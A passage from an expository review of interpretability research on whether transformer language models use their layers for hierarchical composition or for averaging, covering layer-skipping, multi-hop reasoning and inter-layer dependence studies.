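The small networks show that averaging can produce the observed pattern, but they don't rule out that composition could too. Neither of the networks they imitated was built around a hierarchy of features, so the experiment had no example of composition for comparison. The small networks also lacked attention, which language models use to gather information from other tokens in the best-traced examples of composition, including induction heads.

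The exponent doesn't rule out composition either. If the share of predictions that need more than $\ell$ levels happened to fall as $1/\ell$, a fully hierarchical model would have the same loss curve. Liu and colleagues reject composition mainly because of how the stream changes, but they acknowledge that other mechanisms could produce similar results.

Their expectation that simple inputs should stop changing early is reasonable, but it doesn't have to hold. A model may settle on an easy word early and still use the remaining layers to adjust its probabilities or prepare information for later tokens. Gupta and colleagues found that predictions settle at different depths. Punctuation and words such as "the" and "of" tended to appear among the top predictions in earlier layers than nouns and verbs did. One of their models was Pythia-6.9B, from the same family in which nearly all tokens move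 evenly through the middle layers. Tokens can therefore move evenly even when the model settles on its predictions at very different depths.

We also can't tell what each step contains from the fact that the steps are equal in size. If every layer in a perfect hierarchy turned the stream by 20 degrees to add one new kind of feature, all tokens would move evenly, and neighbouring steps could point in unrelated directions because each added something new. A decisive feature may also be small. Adding a vector of length 3 at right angles to a stream of length 100 turns the stream by less than 2 degrees, but a later layer that reads that direction could change its output completely.

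The shrinking steps, together with the match between layers at the same relative depth, make it unlikely that every added layer is a new level in the models studied. These models could still have a weaker form of hierarchy, with a modest number of levels that each occupy many layers. Liu and colleagues suggest that layers may form functional groups, with averaging inside each group.

### Whether harder questions use more layers

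A model that solves a multi-step question in order should need the information for the last step in later layers. Csordás and colleagues tested this by replacing the residual stream at one token and one layer with an uninformative average. In an arithmetic problem, Llama 3.1 8B needed all the tokens until about the middle of the network, and it did not need those for later steps in later layers than those for earlier steps.

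They also calculated a depth score for many questions. If $e_l$ is the effect of skipping layer $l$ on later tokens, the score is

$$d=\frac{\sum_l l\,e_l}{\sum_l e_l}$$

which rises when deeper layers matter more. The score did not increase with the number of facts that a question chained together, or with the difficulty of competition maths problems. Each level of difficulty included 20 examples.

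Csordás and colleagues take this as a sign that the models do not compose intermediate results. That goes too far, because a model can combine several pieces of information in parallel, as Claude 3.5 Haiku does when it adds 36 and 59. A longer problem need not take proportionally more layers if the model works on its parts in parallel.

A hard problem also includes easy tokens. A model that writes out its reasoning can put an intermediate result into the text and read it back, so it doesn't have to do all the reasoning in a single prediction. Hu and colleagues give a similar explanation for why long-reasoning models improve without using more depth. Difficulty varies even within short answers. Gupta and colleagues found that when an answer such as "New York City" takes several tokens, the first token needs the most layers and the rest appear in much earlier layers. Averaging over the answer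 hides this difference.

Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026), in *Do Transformers Use Their Depth Adaptively?*, avoided both problems by using questions whose answer is a single token. Their short stories describe family relations. For example, if Michael has a son called John and John has a sister called Elizabeth, the model must answer that Elizabeth is Michael's "daughter". The number of relations to combine ranged from 2 to 10, with 100 stories for each number. The researchers tested models with up to 14 billion parameters.

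In some of the larger models, including Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, correct answers to short chains began to appear several layers earlier than correct answers to long ones. Smaller models showed little difference, but they were also poor at the task, so they may not have carried out any multi-step computation successfully.

Curth and colleagues then changed one relation in a story and restored the original activations at a single token and layer. If this brought back the original answer, the information about that relation was still at that token or had already reached it. In longer stories, information generally began moving to other tokens at an earlier layer. The models therefore used more layers to combine the relations, partly because they started earlier. A depth score that rises only when later layers matter more could stay the same or even fall when this happens.

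The effect became clearer after the researchers trained GPT-2 and Pythia models on 1,000 such stories. When they adjusted every weight, answers to longer chains appeared later in the network, but the models lost their general ability to predict text. When they made limited adjustments to the attention blocks alone, the models kept that ability and still used more layers to combine relations in longer stories, although answers to longer chains did not appear any later. Having to handle all kinds of text may limit how many layers a model can devote to any one kind of reasoning.

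A model trained from the start on multi-step questions can use its layers in a strict sequence. In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, Yao, Du and colleagues (2025) trained the smallest version of GPT-2 on facts about 500 invented people, such as who taught whom, and on questions that chained up to four of these facts. In the model for four-step questions, they replaced activations with ones from a question that differed in one intermediate person. Changing the first person had the greatest effect in layer 1, and changing the second mattered mainly in layers 2 and 3. Changing the third and fourth mattered in deeper layers. This order would be expected if each step used the previous step's result.

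Learning this sequence took about 20,000 training examples for two-step questions, 200,000 for three-step questions and 2 million for four-step questions. Teaching the shorter chains first reduced the four-step figure to about 100,000. Yao and colleagues found that so much data was needed mainly because of the number of possible combinations of relations. Ordinary text may contain too few examples of any long chain for a model to learn it as a sequence of layers.

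They also proved a lower limit on the number of layers $L$ needed for $k$ steps. It applies to some sets of facts, and only if the person named in the question does not affect where the model attends:

$$L\ge\frac{k}{8pdH}$$

Here $p$ is the number of bits per value, $d$ is the width and $H$ is the number of attention heads. With 16 bits, $8pdH=8\times16\times768\times12$, or about 1.2 million, for the small GPT-2. The limit therefore allows a single layer to answer a four-step question. The evidence for step-by-step lookup in this model comes from the experiments, not the theorem.

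*Do Agents Think Deeper?* (Cui and Luo, 2026) reports that models use more of their depth when they work as agents, calling tools and reacting to the results over several turns. Skipping middle and deep layers had little effect on later tokens in the first turn but a large effect by the fourth. However, the text grows with every turn, and the paper's measure of how layers affect one another takes the largest effect at any position, so longer text alone could raise it. Comparing early and late turns at the same text length would show how much of the increase comes from the planning itself.

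### How layers depend on each other

If most layers only averaged out each other's errors, one would expect few of them to rely on particular combinations of earlier results. Kim and Lim (2026), in *Functional Depth Is Learned*, looked for computation that appears only when several neighbouring layers are all present. For three layers, let $g_3$ be what the third layer adds to the stream. The joint part is

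$$U=g_3(\text{both earlier layers})-g_3(\text{first only})-g_3(\text{second only})+g_3(\text{neither})$$

A neuron in the third layer that detects "New York" might output 0.5 if one earlier layer has supplied "New" and another "York", and 0 otherwise. The joint part is then 0.5 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 0.5. If the neuron instead added 1 for each word regardless of the other, the joint part would be 2 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 0.

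Kim and Lim divided the size of the joint part by the size of what the last layer adds when all the others are present. In Pythia-6.9B, this ratio rose during training from 0.11 to 0.54 for groups of three layers and from 0.02 to 1.40 for groups of six. The ratio can exceed 1 because the joint part combines several outputs rather than being a share of one. It also rose in all six other models they studied, for every group size from two to six.

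The models also rely on this joint computation. Removing it for groups of three layers in Pythia-6.9B multiplied the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, by 809, while removing a random vector of the same size only doubled it. The gap was much smaller in Amber-7B, another open model, where the same two removals multiplied perplexity by 1.8 and 1.05.

In Pythia-410m, the joint computation became concentrated in fairly early layers, though not the very first ones. This agrees with the skipping experiments, in which layers in the first half influenced later ones most. Liu and colleagues found even updates for nearly every token in this same model, but the joint computation means that independent averaging cannot be the whole explanation there. This dependence between layers does not establish a hierarchy, however, because a layer can depend on another by correcting its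 mistake, without building a higher-level feature.

### Why traced circuits can still exist

The circuits researchers have traced don't require many levels. An induction head needs two attention heads in different layers, and Claude 3.5 Haiku needs only a few steps to get from Dallas to Texas to Austin. In the line-breaking task, it counts characters almost entirely within its first two layers. All of this could fit into the layers of a network that build on each other, leaving the rest to refine the output.

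Averages describe what most layers usually do, so they can also miss rare composition. If 1% of tokens needed a calculation that moved the important layers 20 places deeper, the average would move by only 0.2 layers. Csordás and colleagues took maximum effects in their skipping tests to avoid this, but ten maths problems are unlikely to include every unusual mechanism. Circuit studies have the opposite weakness. They show what a few features can do on particular prompts, and researchers publish the cases where they found a readable sequence of steps.

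A single circuit may contain both averaging and composition. Liu and colleagues gave Pythia-12b the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown" and disrupted the landmark's name so that the model no longer predicted "Seattle". They then restored the original activations at one layer and token at a time. Restoring activations in either of two groups of layers could recover the answer. The earlier group apparently retrieved facts about the Space Needle, and the later one used the word "downtown" to select the city. Within each group, the effect fluctuated from layer to layer, which suggests that many layers perform the same function.

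On this account, the network averages within each group and composes features between groups. The seven Copenhagen features chained together in one attribution graph may be such a group. Counting them as seven levels would exaggerate the hierarchy, but together they could still form one step in a longer computation. Greff and colleagues proposed a similar account of residual image networks.

This makes it likely that adding layers mostly enlarges the groups and rarely creates new ones. A more decisive test would trace the same behaviour in a shallow and a deep model from one family, and check whether the deep model uses an intermediate feature that the shallow one lacks. Comparisons of whole layers can't show this, because they don't identify the features in each layer.
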